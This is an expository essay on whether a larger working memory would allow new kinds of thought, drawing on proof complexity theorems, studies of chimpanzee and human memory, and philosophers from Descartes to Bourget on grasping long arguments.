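A short proof can still require a lot of memory. Resolution is a proof system with only one rule. From "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet", for example, the rule gives "the sprinkler is on or the road is wet". Suppose a person writes a proof on a blackboard and can use only the lines currently on it. They can erase lines to make room, and copy the starting assumptions onto the board again whenever they like.

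Eli Ben-Sasson and Jakob Nordström proved in *Short proofs may be spacious* (2008) that some sets of about n assumptions have proofs with only about n lines, but that every proof needs on the order of n/log n lines on the board at the same time. For a million assumptions, that is about 50,000 lines, ignoring constants. Someone with a much smaller board can't make up for it by writing a longer proof, because resolution has no proof that would fit. (Ben-Sasson and Nordström studied the relation between length and space further in *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity* (2010).)

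For a person, though, the blackboard is external memory. Each step takes two lines and produces a third, so a person with a large enough board never has to think about more than three lines at once. The theorem would limit human thought only if a person had to keep the whole board in mind, either because they had nothing to write on or because they needed to do more than follow the steps.

### Five cups and a ball

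In 1989 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that a memory with only five possible states is enough to solve a large class of problems, including finding out which side won a vote, however many people voted. An ordinary count of 1,000 votes needs 1,001 states, one for each possible total.

The memory in Barrington's construction is always in one of five states, rather than holding five items. It therefore stores about 2.3 bits, less than a single decimal digit, which is far less than a person's working memory holds.

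His method works like a trick with five cups in numbered positions and a ball under one of them. The ball's position is the only thing to remember. Suppose the ball starts at position 1, and the question is whether two statements, A and B, are both true. There are two shuffles. One moves the ball from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, or 5 to 1. The other moves it from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, or 2 to 1. The instructions are:

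1. If A is true, do the one-place shuffle.
2. If B is true, do the other shuffle.
3. If A is true, undo the one-place shuffle.
4. If B is true, undo the other shuffle.

If only A is true, the ball goes from 1 to 2 and back. If only B is true, it goes from 1 to 3 and back. But if both are true, it goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5, and ends at 3. The shuffles don't cancel because they are undone in the wrong order.

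Together, the four steps make a new shuffle that happens only when A and B are both true. Like the original shuffles, it moves all five positions round in a single loop, so it can be used as a step in a longer set of instructions. "Or" and "not" work in a similar way. Each extra layer of "and" or "or" makes the instructions four times as long, so a rule with ten layers takes about a million steps. Deciding a vote takes few enough layers that the number of steps is manageable for a computer.

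A worker using Barrington's method needs only five states of memory because they can look at the same vote many times. The person in the earlier bracket example heard each bracket only once, and couldn't tell whether two rows were the same length even with 1,000 states. Barrington's method also relies on a long list of instructions, stored outside the five-state memory, to determine which vote to look at next, and someone has to keep their place in that list. The method shows how little a mind has to hold when everything else is on paper. The worker understands as little as Turing's forgetful clerk, since the position of a ball partway through means nothing to the person moving it.

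### A trillion steps in a few million places

A calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done with about √(t log t) places in memory, even if it keeps producing results that it uses much later. Williams (2025) showed this in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*. For the previous 50 years, the best general method needed about t/log t places. For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, the new method needs about six million places instead of 25 billion.

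Williams's method divides the calculation into blocks of steps. When a block depends on the result of an earlier one, the method recalculates that result instead of storing it. The earlier block may depend on others that also have to be recalculated, so many half-finished results can pile up. A trillion steps make about 160,000 blocks of six million steps each, and storing a result at every level of this chain of recalculations would still take a trillion places in memory. Williams avoided this with a technique that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which lets all the levels share the same memory, apart from a few notes for each level.

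A lifetime of calculation at one step per second is about 2.2 billion steps. By the same formula, a person could do all of it with about 260,000 symbols on paper at any time, which would fill a short book. But the running time of Williams's method grows exponentially with the size of a block, so redoing a trillion-step calculation this way would take a number of steps with something like two million digits. Williams leaves open whether a compromise could save somewhat less memory and run in a reasonable time.

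His theorem concerns all the memory a calculation uses, including the paper, so it doesn't directly say how much a person has to keep in mind. It does warn against assuming that a task needs a large memory because every known method uses one. Experts had widely believed for decades that savings on this scale were impossible. (The proof doesn't cover all machines that can jump straight to any address in memory, as ordinary computers do.)

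Williams also proved that some problems fit in n places but take close to n² steps on these machines, however much memory is available. Such a problem might fit in a million places but take nearly a trillion steps, so a mind with an enormous memory would also have to be fast to solve it.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Many of these theorems are about the worst case, which may be rare. In Munro and Paterson's proof, an adversary who knows the listener's method arranges the numbers to defeat it. If the numbers come in random order and the listener accepts a small risk of failure, they need about 1,000 places for one pass instead of 500,001, and about 32 for two passes, ignoring constant factors. The listener keeps a group of neighbouring numbers around the middle of those heard so far, and counts how many they have discarded above and below that group.

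An approximate answer needs even less memory. *A Tight Lower Bound for Comparison-Based Quantile Summaries* (2019) describes a one-pass method that finds a number close to the median, with a guaranteed limit on the error, using far fewer places than an exact answer needs. If no guarantee is needed, a random sample of 100 numbers is enough to get a rough estimate. Its median usually falls within the middle fifth of the full sorted list, however long the list is. That would be accurate enough for most people who want a typical salary or house price.

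The order of the list also matters less when it is written down, because a person can look at any number at any time. According to *Finding the Median (Obliviously) with Bounded Space* (2015), Timothy Chan found that the number of looks needed to find the median in this case grows only as n log log_S n, where n is the length of the list and S is the size of the memory. The double logarithm grows so slowly that for a million numbers, a larger memory could reduce the number of looks by only a small factor.

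Aggarwal and Vitter's result for sorting holds on average as well as in the worst case. The result for the shops and suppliers holds for every pair of grids, because the ordinary method does the same multiplications whatever the numbers are. But that second result doesn't apply to a person who uses a different method. For example, a person who notices that all the suppliers charge the same prices has to work out only one bill for each shop, which takes 10,000 multiplications instead of a million. Real problems often have patterns like this, and people use them to form chunks.

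The pebble game leaves out people's long-term memory. A buyer who has dealt with the same suppliers for years may know many prices by heart and rarely have to look them up. A model with four places of fast memory and a sheet of paper is too pessimistic for that buyer, though it fits someone seeing the prices for the first time.

In one respect, the figures make a small memory look better than it is, because they are calculated for a person who follows the best possible plan for what to read, write down and forget. The computer scientist Erik Demaine has helped to show that finding the best plan for an arbitrary calculation is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most experts think there isn't one. Good, learnable plans exist for familiar tasks such as sorting, but someone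 with four places may waste many steps on a poor plan for an unfamiliar calculation. A mind with room for the whole calculation avoids this problem because it never has to decide what to forget.

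## Whether more capacity has produced new kinds of thought in animals and people

Chimpanzees seem to hold fewer items in working memory than people do, and no chimpanzee has proved a theorem or planned an event as complex as a wedding. If a smaller working memory is the reason, extra capacity has produced new kinds of thought at least once, and a further increase might do so again.

### One general increase

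Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, trace human intelligence to a genetic increase in "information capacity", the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They oppose what they call silver-bullet theories, which explain human uniqueness by a single special ability, such as grammar or working out what others are thinking. A special ability for grammar wouldn't explain why people also make better tools or do better on tests as simple as remembering objects.

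The two psychologists think the increase came from a greater density of neurons in the cortex. Human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer than other primates do, so a change in this timing could have affected most of the cortex at once. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon summed up the theory by saying that Darwin was right that humans and other primates differ in degree, but that those differences lead to differences in kind.

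Information capacity includes working memory, but also how fast an animal learns, how long it remembers and how well it controls its impulses. So even if the theory is right, holding more items at once may have been only a small part of the change.

The first of the theory's three predictions is that if people just have more of what other primates have, other primates should manage easy versions of supposedly human tasks. They often do. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children copied the three-stage solution. A language-trained bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it understood word order. It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simple grammar but more things to remember.

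The second prediction is that species should differ on basic tests of learning and memory that have nothing to do with language or tools. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected many such results, including these:

| Test | Other primates | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to learn to pick the odd object out of three (90% correct) | Chimpanzees 2,208, monkeys 3,508 | Six-year-olds 96 |
| Trials needed to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | Macaques 400 | 30 |
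| Longest series of locations repeated better than chance | Baboons 4 | 6 |

The gaps in the first two rows are very large, but they partly reflect how quickly each species works out what the experimenter wants. A six-year-old has had years of practice at games with adults and knows the word "different". Only the third row measures how many items an animal can hold in mind, and the gap there is much smaller.

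The third prediction, that a small increase in capacity can produce an entirely new ability, matters most for a mind with more working memory.

### What it takes to notice ABAB

Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. Someone who has seen only AB or ABA has no reason to think that a pair of letters is repeating, because the repetition becomes visible only with the fourth letter. They conclude that a learner with room for fewer than four items could memorise pieces of such sequences but would never find the pattern. An animal whose memory grew from three items to four would therefore gain a new kind of knowledge.

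The example is less clear-cut when the sequence continues. Someone who hears ABABABAB and remembers only the last three letters has ABA in mind, then BAB, then ABA again, and could notice that the first and third letters always match. The shortest complete example has four letters, but three places in memory are enough to find the pattern in a longer one. Two places are not enough, because the learner can find out only that B follows A and A follows B, which doesn't help with CDCD.

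Cantlon and Piantadosi also used a computer model that searches for short programs to describe a sequence. For abbabbabb, the program pairs b with b, pairs a with the result, and repeats that three times. If each operation, letter and number counts as one symbol, the program has seven symbols, two fewer than the sequence. For abbabb, the program still has seven symbols but the sequence has only six, so a learner might as well memorise the letters. They found that short sequences generally had no program shorter than the sequence itself. The learner could detect patterns once it could use more than four or five items.

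This gives a reason to expect a threshold close to the human limit. But its exact position depends on what the learner already knows, because a learner with better chunks can find the same rule with less working memory. For example, if "abb" were a single familiar chunk, the program would need only three symbols (repeat, abb, and the number of times), and it would save space even for abbabb.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's other mathematical evidence comes from the theory of computation. A machine whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, those that a fixed amount of memory can handle. It cannot match rows of opening and closing brackets, for example. They take this as a case where slightly more memory makes a qualitative difference.

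The theorem compares memory that grows with the problem to memory that doesn't, though, so it doesn't distinguish chimpanzees from people. Two items, four items and a thousand items are all fixed amounts. A person doing sums in their head has fixed memory, as does a chimpanzee or a machine with a thousand places and nothing to write on. If the person uses a pencil and paper, their memory can grow with the problem, because they can always get another sheet.

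Children provide more direct evidence, because researchers can observe their capacity as it grows. Around the age of five, most children begin to understand that someone can hold a false belief, such as thinking that a toy is still where they left it after someone else has moved it. Among children aged three to five, the number of things a child could relate to one another explained 80% of the improvement with age on tests of false belief. Older children also know more words and have spent more time with other people, so this result doesn't prove that greater capacity caused the improvement, but it is what the theory predicts.

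### Two stones and a nut

In *Working Memory* (2008), the anthropologist Dwight Read reached a similar view by estimating that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, or at most three. Much of his evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees crack nuts by putting them on one loose stone and hitting them with another. Over 16 years, researchers recorded 29 chimpanzees there aged three or more. Seven never learned to crack nuts, although they could watch the others. Those seven typically used only two of the three objects (the nut and two stones). One seven-year-old female, for example, would put the nut on a stone and hit it with her hand or foot.

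At Taï in Côte d'Ivoire, where chimpanzees use tree roots and flat rock as anvils, all of them crack nuts. Read argues that because these anvils are fixed, the chimpanzees need to keep only the nut and the hammer in working memory. That would explain the difference from Bossou, but other researchers describe nut cracking everywhere as two separate steps, putting the nut on the anvil and then hitting it. If they are right, a chimpanzee with room for two items in working memory should be able to crack nuts at Bossou too.

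Read also reanalysed a memory test with a chimpanzee called Ai. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, and Ai had to touch them in ascending order. When she touched the lowest, white squares covered the others. She got the whole order right about 65% of the time. The researchers credited her with a memory for five items, but she could still see the first numeral when she touched it, and the last was under the only square left, so she had to remember at most three locations. If she remembered two and guessed between the last two squares, she would be right half the time.

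With six numerals she got about 30% right. Remembering two locations and guessing the rest would give about 17%, and remembering three would give 50%. Her scores on both tests therefore fall between those expected for two and three locations, as Read says. A later review, *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022), gives an estimate of two, plus or minus one.

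Another of Read's arguments is weaker. Working memory grows steadily in childhood, and he calculated that a chimpanzee following the human growth curve would be able to hold two items by about age three and a half, when chimpanzees learn to crack nuts. But he assumed that human adults can hold seven items. If they can hold only four, the same calculation gives chimpanzees about one item.

### Recursion and stone tools

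Read thinks the missing third or fourth place explains why chimpanzees lack recursion, which means applying a procedure to its own result. People use recursion when they put one sentence inside another, as in "Mary thinks that it is raining", and then put the result inside a third. Read argues that two places are too few for recursion and that three are barely enough. Children start to understand sentences with relative clauses at about five, when, according to his growth curve, they have three places.

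Manrique, Read and Walker (2024), in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*, give a clearer example of what room for a third item in working memory might add. An animal with room for two items can compare a strange creature with a dangerous one it knows, notice the resemblance and run away. To stay calm when the creature can't reach it, the animal has to consider the comparison and the situation together, which takes room for three items. Manrique and colleagues think causal reasoning and planning need at least that much.

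Read looked for the same change in the archaeological record. Around 50,000 years ago, toolmakers widely adopted a way of striking long blades from a stone so that each blow prepared the stone for the next. Read calls this true recursion. He also matched the increasing complexity of tools with increasing brain size. In *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, Coolidge and Wynn (2005) had suggested a more sudden change, in which a mutation 60,000 to 130,000 years ago enlarged either working memory in general or only the store for speech sounds.

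The tools are poor evidence about working memory. Once the stone is ready, a toolmaker who strikes a hundred blades has to think about only one blow at a time, because the results of the earlier blows are visible in the stone. Inventing the method may have taken more working memory than using it, but only one person had to invent it. Brain size is a doubtful measure too, as Read has since argued with his co-authors in the 2024 paper. They point out that some people with very small brains have normal intelligence, and they question whether skull sizes can reveal how working memory evolved.

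### A chimpanzee who seemed to beat people

The most famous challenge to the idea that chimpanzees have small working memories is a 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, which reported that young chimpanzees had an extraordinary working memory for numerals. The best of them was Ayumu, the son of the chimpanzee Ai. After seeing numerals on a screen for a fraction of a second, he could touch the squares that replaced them in numerical order.

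Accounts of how well the chimpanzees did vary widely. Read says one of them put nine numerals in order after seeing them for only 210 milliseconds. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees practised for a year and then performed within the human range on five numerals but worse than people on six (65% correct against 80%).

The comparison was also unfair to the people, who hadn't had a year of practice. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) each let people practise the task, and the trained people matched Ayumu. Like S.F. with his digits, they had got better at one task, and there is no reason to think their working memory had grown overall.

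Read has a different objection. Ayumu had no time to look around the screen in 210 milliseconds, so he may have used a lingering image of the whole display, as Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested. People in Sperling's experiment kept a similar image for less than a second. If Ayumu's lasted longer, he could read locations from it one at a time without relating them to each other. An excellent memory for locations would still not let an ape do most of what people use working memory for.

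### Relations, symbols and culture

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that humans differ from other animals in kind, and that the crucial difference is that humans understand relations between relations. For example, a person can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they think this ability affects abstract thought, causal reasoning, the understanding of other minds and cultural innovation.

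To test whether an animal understands relations between relations, experimenters show it a pair of identical shapes, AA, and let it choose between BB and CD. The right choice is BB, because its two shapes also match. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that crows can learn this, which should be impossible if only humans have this ability. But an animal could also choose correctly by noticing that AA and BB both look less varied than CD. Manrique and colleagues describe a study in which most four- and five-year-olds seemed to do the task that way, and children didn't reliably use the ideas of "same" and "different" until they were six.

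The two theories may partly describe the same limit. Comparing two relations involves four items, so a mind without room for four will have trouble with it whether or not it also lacks a special ability. To tell the theories apart, researchers would have to find an animal that can hold four items but still can't compare relations, or increase an animal's capacity and see whether it starts comparing them. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that no one has yet done the causal experiments.

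Chimpanzees that have learned one plastic token for "same" and another for "different" do much better at comparing relations. A likely reason is that the token turns a relation into one item. The pairs AA and BB each become "same", so the chimpanzee has to compare only two things. Training hasn't enlarged its working memory, yet it can do something that untrained chimpanzees usually can't. This is one of the best demonstrations that better chunking can produce a new kind of thought.

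Culture can have the same effect on people. The encyclopedia reports that exact concepts of large numbers, which researchers once assumed everyone has, depend on cultural tools such as number words, and that some people don't have them. Nobody supposes that those people have smaller working memories. So some differences in kind between human thoughts come from what people have learned, and differences between species might too.

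An animal can benefit from a culture only if it is able to learn from it. Apes with more than four years of language training produce an average of about 1.6 words at a time, roughly the same as a two-year-old child, while three-year-olds produce three or four. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others is especially demanding because a pupil has to keep up with the teacher's pace. Culture and capacity are therefore hard to separate as explanations. More capacity may have allowed people to acquire language, and language may then have produced most of the new kinds of thought.

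### People with more and less working memory

Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences between individual people, but those differences help test the idea of a threshold. In Cowan's rhyming-game experiment, adults' scores ranged from about two digits to almost six. If certain kinds of thought need four places, people at the bottom of that range should lack them, yet they speak in full sentences and understand analogies. The test may have underestimated their capacity, or long-term memory may have compensated for a small one. Either way, a score of two means something very different in an adult human than in a chimpanzee.

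People who score higher on working-memory tests tend to reason better. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined 86 studies in 2005 and found a clear correlation between working memory and intelligence, but thought it was too low for the two to be the same thing. Two groups of critics, one led by Oberauer and the other by Michael Kane, replied that the connection was considerably stronger, although they agreed that the abilities were not identical. Much of the dispute was about how to estimate the correlation between the underlying abilities from correlations between individual tests, which are noisy and partly measure other things.

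The cause of the correlation matters more here than its size. Read and colleagues mention research suggesting that working memory and reasoning are correlated because both require control of attention. Alternatively, both may depend on links between items, which is Oberauer's view. In *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, Goecke, Schmitz and Wilhelm (2021) had 115 people make quick choices in simple tasks while keeping two, four or six links in mind. Participants worked less efficiently with more links, and how well they coped with the links helped predict their working-memory capacity even after accounting for their general speed.

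Even a perfect correlation between working memory and reasoning wouldn't show that extra capacity produces new kinds of thought. Reasoning could improve a little with each increase in working memory, which would be a difference of degree. If there were a threshold instead, nearly everyone below a certain capacity would fail some type of problem, and nearly everyone above it would succeed.

It would be more informative to enlarge people's working memories and see how their thinking changed. Many companies have sold training programs that they claim do this. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of many training experiments. They found that people improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but found no convincing evidence that their reasoning improved more than that of people who had spent the time on another activity.

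The more likely explanation for this result is that the training taught people tricks for particular tasks without changing their capacity much, though it could also mean that working memory doesn't limit reasoning. If capacity barely changed, the experiments provide little evidence about what a real increase would do, and nobody has yet found a way to produce one in healthy adults and test its effect on reasoning.

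### From two items to a thousand

Chimpanzees hold about two items in working memory and people about four, so the evidence covers a single doubling. Going from four to a thousand would take about eight more. Extrapolating that far from two points deserves little trust, particularly because humans also have many more neurons, a longer childhood, language, and teachers.

People also use their four places differently than chimpanzees do. Manrique and colleagues think that a chimpanzee's working memory holds about two items however one measures it, whereas people can stretch four items to about seven by rehearsing and grouping them. The ability to stretch a small memory may therefore be what sets people apart, and a machine with a thousand places wouldn't necessarily be better at it.

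Cantlon and Piantadosi's model does not limit memory to four places. They write that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend, and the model suggests why. To notice that a unit of three letters is repeating, a learner has to compare each letter with the one three letters earlier, which takes four places in memory. Noticing a repeating unit of 999 letters takes a thousand. A mind with a thousand places could notice the repetition while listening, but a person would hear what sounded like an endless random string.

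But a person who suspected a repetition could find it on paper, whereas a chimpanzee can't do anything similar. The person would write the sequence on two strips, put one above the other, and slide the lower strip along one letter at a time until the letters matched. If the sequence contains only As and Bs in no obvious order, a wrong position usually shows a mismatch within the first few letters. At one comparison per second, the search would take about an hour.

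The main reason to doubt that the step from apes to people will repeat itself is that people, unlike apes, can make up for a small working memory by writing down intermediate results and following a general method. A machine could have more working memory than people, but both would be able to use external memory. If the important threshold was the ability to extend one's mind with language and writing, people have already crossed it, as Deutsch's argument for universal explainers also implies. The theorem about machines with growing memories is consistent with this view.

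The person with the strips of paper has the advantage of already knowing what a repetition is, from seeing patterns as short as ABAB. Similarly, people can learn the odd-or-even rule for the five switches from a staircase light with two switches, where flipping either one changes the light, and then apply it to any number of switches. A mind with two places couldn't have learned about repetition in this way, because even the easiest case was too big for it. People would be in the same position only if there were a kind of pattern whose smallest example needed far more than four places, and which no chunk or comparison with a simpler pattern could help them recognise.

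## Thoughts that might need more held at once than any human can hold

A person can check and agree with every line of a long argument and still not see why the conclusion is true. Something seems to be missing, and if people can't supply it by taking more steps, it may be a thought that only a mind with a larger working memory could have. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have been trying to say what is missing.

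### Running through a chain

René Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, asked how people can be certain of conclusions that depend on more than they can take in at once. (He probably wrote the book in the 1620s and never finished it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method*.) He used "intuition" to mean a clear thought that a person has all at once, such as that a triangle has exactly three sides. Deduction takes time, and he compared it to checking a chain. Someone who has checked that each link joins the next knows that the last is connected to the first, even if they can't see the whole chain at a glance. But they have to remember the links they checked, and Descartes thought memory was weak.

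Suppose a person learns that A is twice B, B is three times C, C is twice D, and D is twice E. They have enough information to compare A with E, but they don't yet see the answer. Descartes advised running through the comparisons repeatedly, faster each time, until one can "seem to have a simultaneous intuition of the whole" (1954 English translation). He claimed that this enlarges the mind's capacity.

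The word "seem" matters because a person who follows the advice may still be taking the comparisons one after another, only faster, or may have replaced them with the single fact that A is 24 times E. That fact is a chunk that leaves out the reasons. If C turns out to be three times D, someone who remembers only the 24 can't correct it to 36, but someone who remembers the comparisons can. A mind that held all four comparisons at once would have the answer and the reasons together. But a person can recover the reasons by going through the chain again, so with four links the difference is small.

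Descartes also noticed that some problems are harder to split than others. In the series 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, each number is the same multiple of the one before. Someone who has only 3 and 12 can find the number between them by multiplying the two and taking the square root, which gives 6. Someone who has only 3 and 24 has to find two missing numbers, and Descartes thought this required thinking of three concepts at once. The problem of finding the three numbers between 3 and 48 can be split, even though more numbers are missing, by first finding the middle number, 12, and then using it to find 6 and 24.

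Finding two missing numbers takes a cube root. In 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved, in effect, that someone who can only do arithmetic and take square roots cannot find certain cube roots exactly, such as the cube root of 2, however many steps they take. But they can get as close as they like. Multiplying the 4th, 16th and 64th roots of 2 together gives about 1.255, and continuing the pattern gets closer to the cube root of 2, which is about 1.260.

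The fourth premise needs an example of a thought that no series of small steps can produce, just as no series of compass-and-straightedge steps can produce Wantzel's cube root. Calculation can't provide one, because Turing's clerk, working in small steps, can reach any answer that a digital computer can. Understanding might provide one, if understanding an answer takes more than reaching it.

### Words in place of thoughts

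Gottfried Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), described how people reason when an idea has too many parts. For example, people reasoning about a figure with a thousand equal sides use the words "side", "equality" and "thousand" without continually thinking through what they mean, and remember that they could explain them if necessary. Leibniz called this blind or symbolic thinking and said that it occurs in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else. He called knowledge intuitive to the extent that someone can keep all the parts of an idea in mind at once.

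People can reason accurately about things they can't picture. For example, nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with 999 sides, but we can still work out the sum of its angles. Lines drawn from one corner cut the figure into 998 triangles, so its angles add up to 998 × 180, or 179,640 degrees. A mind that could picture all thousand sides would learn nothing more about that sum.

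According to Leibniz, the danger of blind thinking is that a complicated idea may contain a contradiction that nobody notices. For example, people understand the words "the fastest possible motion" and may think they have an idea of it. But if a wheel turned at that speed, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster than the rim, so the rim's motion would not be the fastest possible.

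Some contradictions arise only from many statements taken together. Suppose Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carla, and so on through 26 people, the last of whom is older than Anna. Any 25 of these statements could be true together, but all 26 can't. A mind that held them all at once might notice the problem immediately. A person would find it by following the chain step by step, as Descartes recommended, or by drawing arrows on paper. Leibniz thought that a complete analysis would expose any contradiction, and a person can do an analysis one step at a time. So a person who reasons without holding all the statements in mind is more likely to make a mistake, but can make up for it with enough care.

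In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, John Locke writes that he had heard that the mathematician Blaise Pascal, until his health failed, forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since he was old enough to reason. Even so, Pascal could bring his ideas to mind only one after another. Locke supposed that angels might keep all their past knowledge constantly in view, "as in one Picture". The comparison distinguishes a perfect long-term memory, which Pascal supposedly had, from a large working memory. Earlier in the same chapter, *Of Retention*, Locke says that people need a store of ideas because their minds are too narrow to consider many at once.

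Locke thought that having all one's past ideas in view at once, as angels might, would be "no small advantage", but he gave no example of a thought an angel could have and Pascal couldn't. The most likely advantage is noticing things. Pascal would compare two old ideas only if something brought both to mind, whereas an angel would always have both in view. But people often miss things that are in plain sight in a picture, so the angel would also need to be good at looking.

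### Being able to explain something and seeing it

Philosophers today often say that a person who understands something "grasps" it, but they disagree about what grasping is. This affects the fourth premise, because on one account people can build up a grasp in small steps, but on another they may not be able to.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that understanding why something is true means having control of the connection between the reason and the conclusion. A child whose father says faulty wiring burned the house down knows the cause of the fire, but may be unable to say whether it would have started with the power off, or what to check in another house. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

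This account doesn't require a person to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. A student who can answer all the right questions about a proof understands it, even if they have to look at one part at a time. A machine with a larger working memory could answer faster and make fewer mistakes, which would be a better understanding of the same kind.

David Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, thinks abilities are not enough. One of his examples is a reader who knows a proof is correct and has gone through all its steps, but sees how the conclusion follows only after many more readings. Bourget says the reader's beliefs haven't changed, since they already knew that the conclusion followed, but they have gained a grasp of it.

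Bourget also gives an example from arithmetic. People easily see that 7 × 100 = 700. In binary the same fact is 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, and even people who know binary can't see at once that it is true. If people grasped the numbers themselves, the notation wouldn't matter. Bourget concludes that with large numbers people mostly grasp the symbols and the rules for handling them, which lets them imitate a thinker who grasps the numbers. This is what Leibniz called blind thinking, and it also fairly describes a person using pencil and paper to follow a larger mind's reasoning.

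Bourget gives several arguments against explaining grasp by what a person can infer. One is that every fact has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many of them, so if grasp were the share of consequences a person could draw, nobody would grasp anything. This argument defeats a crude version of the ability view, but Hills asks for only a few particular abilities. Bourget's example of the Sun is more persuasive. Someone can know that its volume is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and infer that it is bigger than a house and would make a bad tennis ball, without really grasping how big it is. The number would feel no different to them if the exponent were 19 instead of 18.

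Bourget's own theory is that to grasp something at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that content. He wrote that he knew of no clear endorsement of it in recent philosophy. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, Michaela McSweeney has since accepted his arguments against the inferential view and proposed a related theory, in which people grasp something by matching what they experience to what they think.

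If Bourget is right, the size of a conscious experience limits what a mind can grasp. He allows that people unpack a complicated thought a piece at a time and are conscious of only some aspects of it at any moment. People might then be able to believe, check and use a thought with 200 interdependent parts, but never grasp it whole. A conscious mind with room for larger experiences could grasp it, and writing the thought down would not let a person do the same. This is the most direct argument for a strict difference in kind, but on this theory a machine that isn't conscious grasps nothing, however much information it holds, and many people would not grant that a machine is conscious.

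A shortage of working memory isn't the only reason people fail to grasp something. The Sun's volume is a single number, but people get a better idea of how much bigger the Sun is than the Earth by picturing a basketball beside an apple seed. The picture helps because of what it shows, not how many items it contains.

### Sentences inside sentences

Deeply nested sentences, very long proofs, systems with hundreds of interacting causes, and concepts with many interdependent parts might all need more working memory than people have. For each, it helps to ask whether a person can split it into parts, whether a summary would do instead, and what someone who works in steps would still lack.

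Most readers fail to understand "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", which has only three levels of clauses. In 1999 the linguists Edward Gibson and James Thomas found that readers rated sentences of this depth about as acceptable without the middle verb as with it, apparently because they had lost track of how many verbs they needed. Stephen Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that people work through a nested sentence one phrase at a time and fail when working memory can't hold all the unfinished phrases.

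A mind with more working memory could follow a sentence with a hundred levels of nesting, but a person can take the sentence apart. The last noun goes with the first verb, the next-to-last noun with the second verb, and so on outwards. This gives a hundred short statements with the same combined meaning. Together they are longer than the original but, unlike a summary, they preserve who did what. Wolfram expects that bigger brains might use more words as well as deeper nesting. A single word could then replace a whole phrase, which would be quicker to say but harder to adjust.

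Layers of "every" and "some" are harder to take apart. For example, a sequence of numbers approaches a limit if for every margin of error there is some point in the sequence after which every number is within that margin of the limit. This definition has three layers, and many mathematics students struggle with it. In a 1967 textbook, the logician Hartley Rogers suggested that people can't cope with more than four or five layers, and that many mathematical inventions help them manage one or two more. Logicians have proved that in the language of arithmetic, each extra layer makes it possible to state things that no sentence with fewer layers can, however long it is.

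People can add words to the language, which weakens this apparent example of what the fourth premise requires. Once they have learned what "approaches" means, they can use it in a new definition as if it had no layers. A single rule can even cover any number of layers. "White can force checkmate within 20 moves" means that White has a move such that for every reply White has a move, and so on through nearly 40 layers. Chess players understand it easily, because forcing mate within 20 moves means making a move after which every reply lets White force mate within 19. They know exactly what the sentence means, even if they have no idea how White would do it. Nested sentences therefore give little support even to a practical difference in kind, except where someone has to understand them as fast as another mind speaks.

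### Proofs that nobody can take in

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976, using more than a thousand hours of computer time. The outline of their proof is short. If any map needs five colours, there must be a smallest map that does. Appel and Haken found a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that if a map needing five colours contains any of these arrangements, some smaller map needs five colours too. So there can't be a smallest such map, which means that no map needs five colours.

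Nobody can check the arrangements by hand. A later proof by Neil Robertson and colleagues (1997) reduced the list to 633, but the largest arrangements have a ring of 14 regions around them. There are 199,291 essentially different ways to colour such a ring, and someone who considered one a minute without sleeping would need 138 days for one arrangement. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians can't survey the original proof, and so have to accept the theorem partly on the kind of evidence an experiment provides. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version that a computer could check line by line. AI systems in 2026 also write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which a program can check even if no person reads them.

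Descartes used "enumeration" to mean drawing one conclusion from many separate facts when the mind can't grasp them all at once, and he warned that one omission destroys the certainty of the result. The four-colour proof uses a similar method, and it is very easy to split up because each arrangement can be checked separately. The outline also summarises the proof well. Someone who knows only the outline can't say why a particular arrangement fails, but they can look it up.

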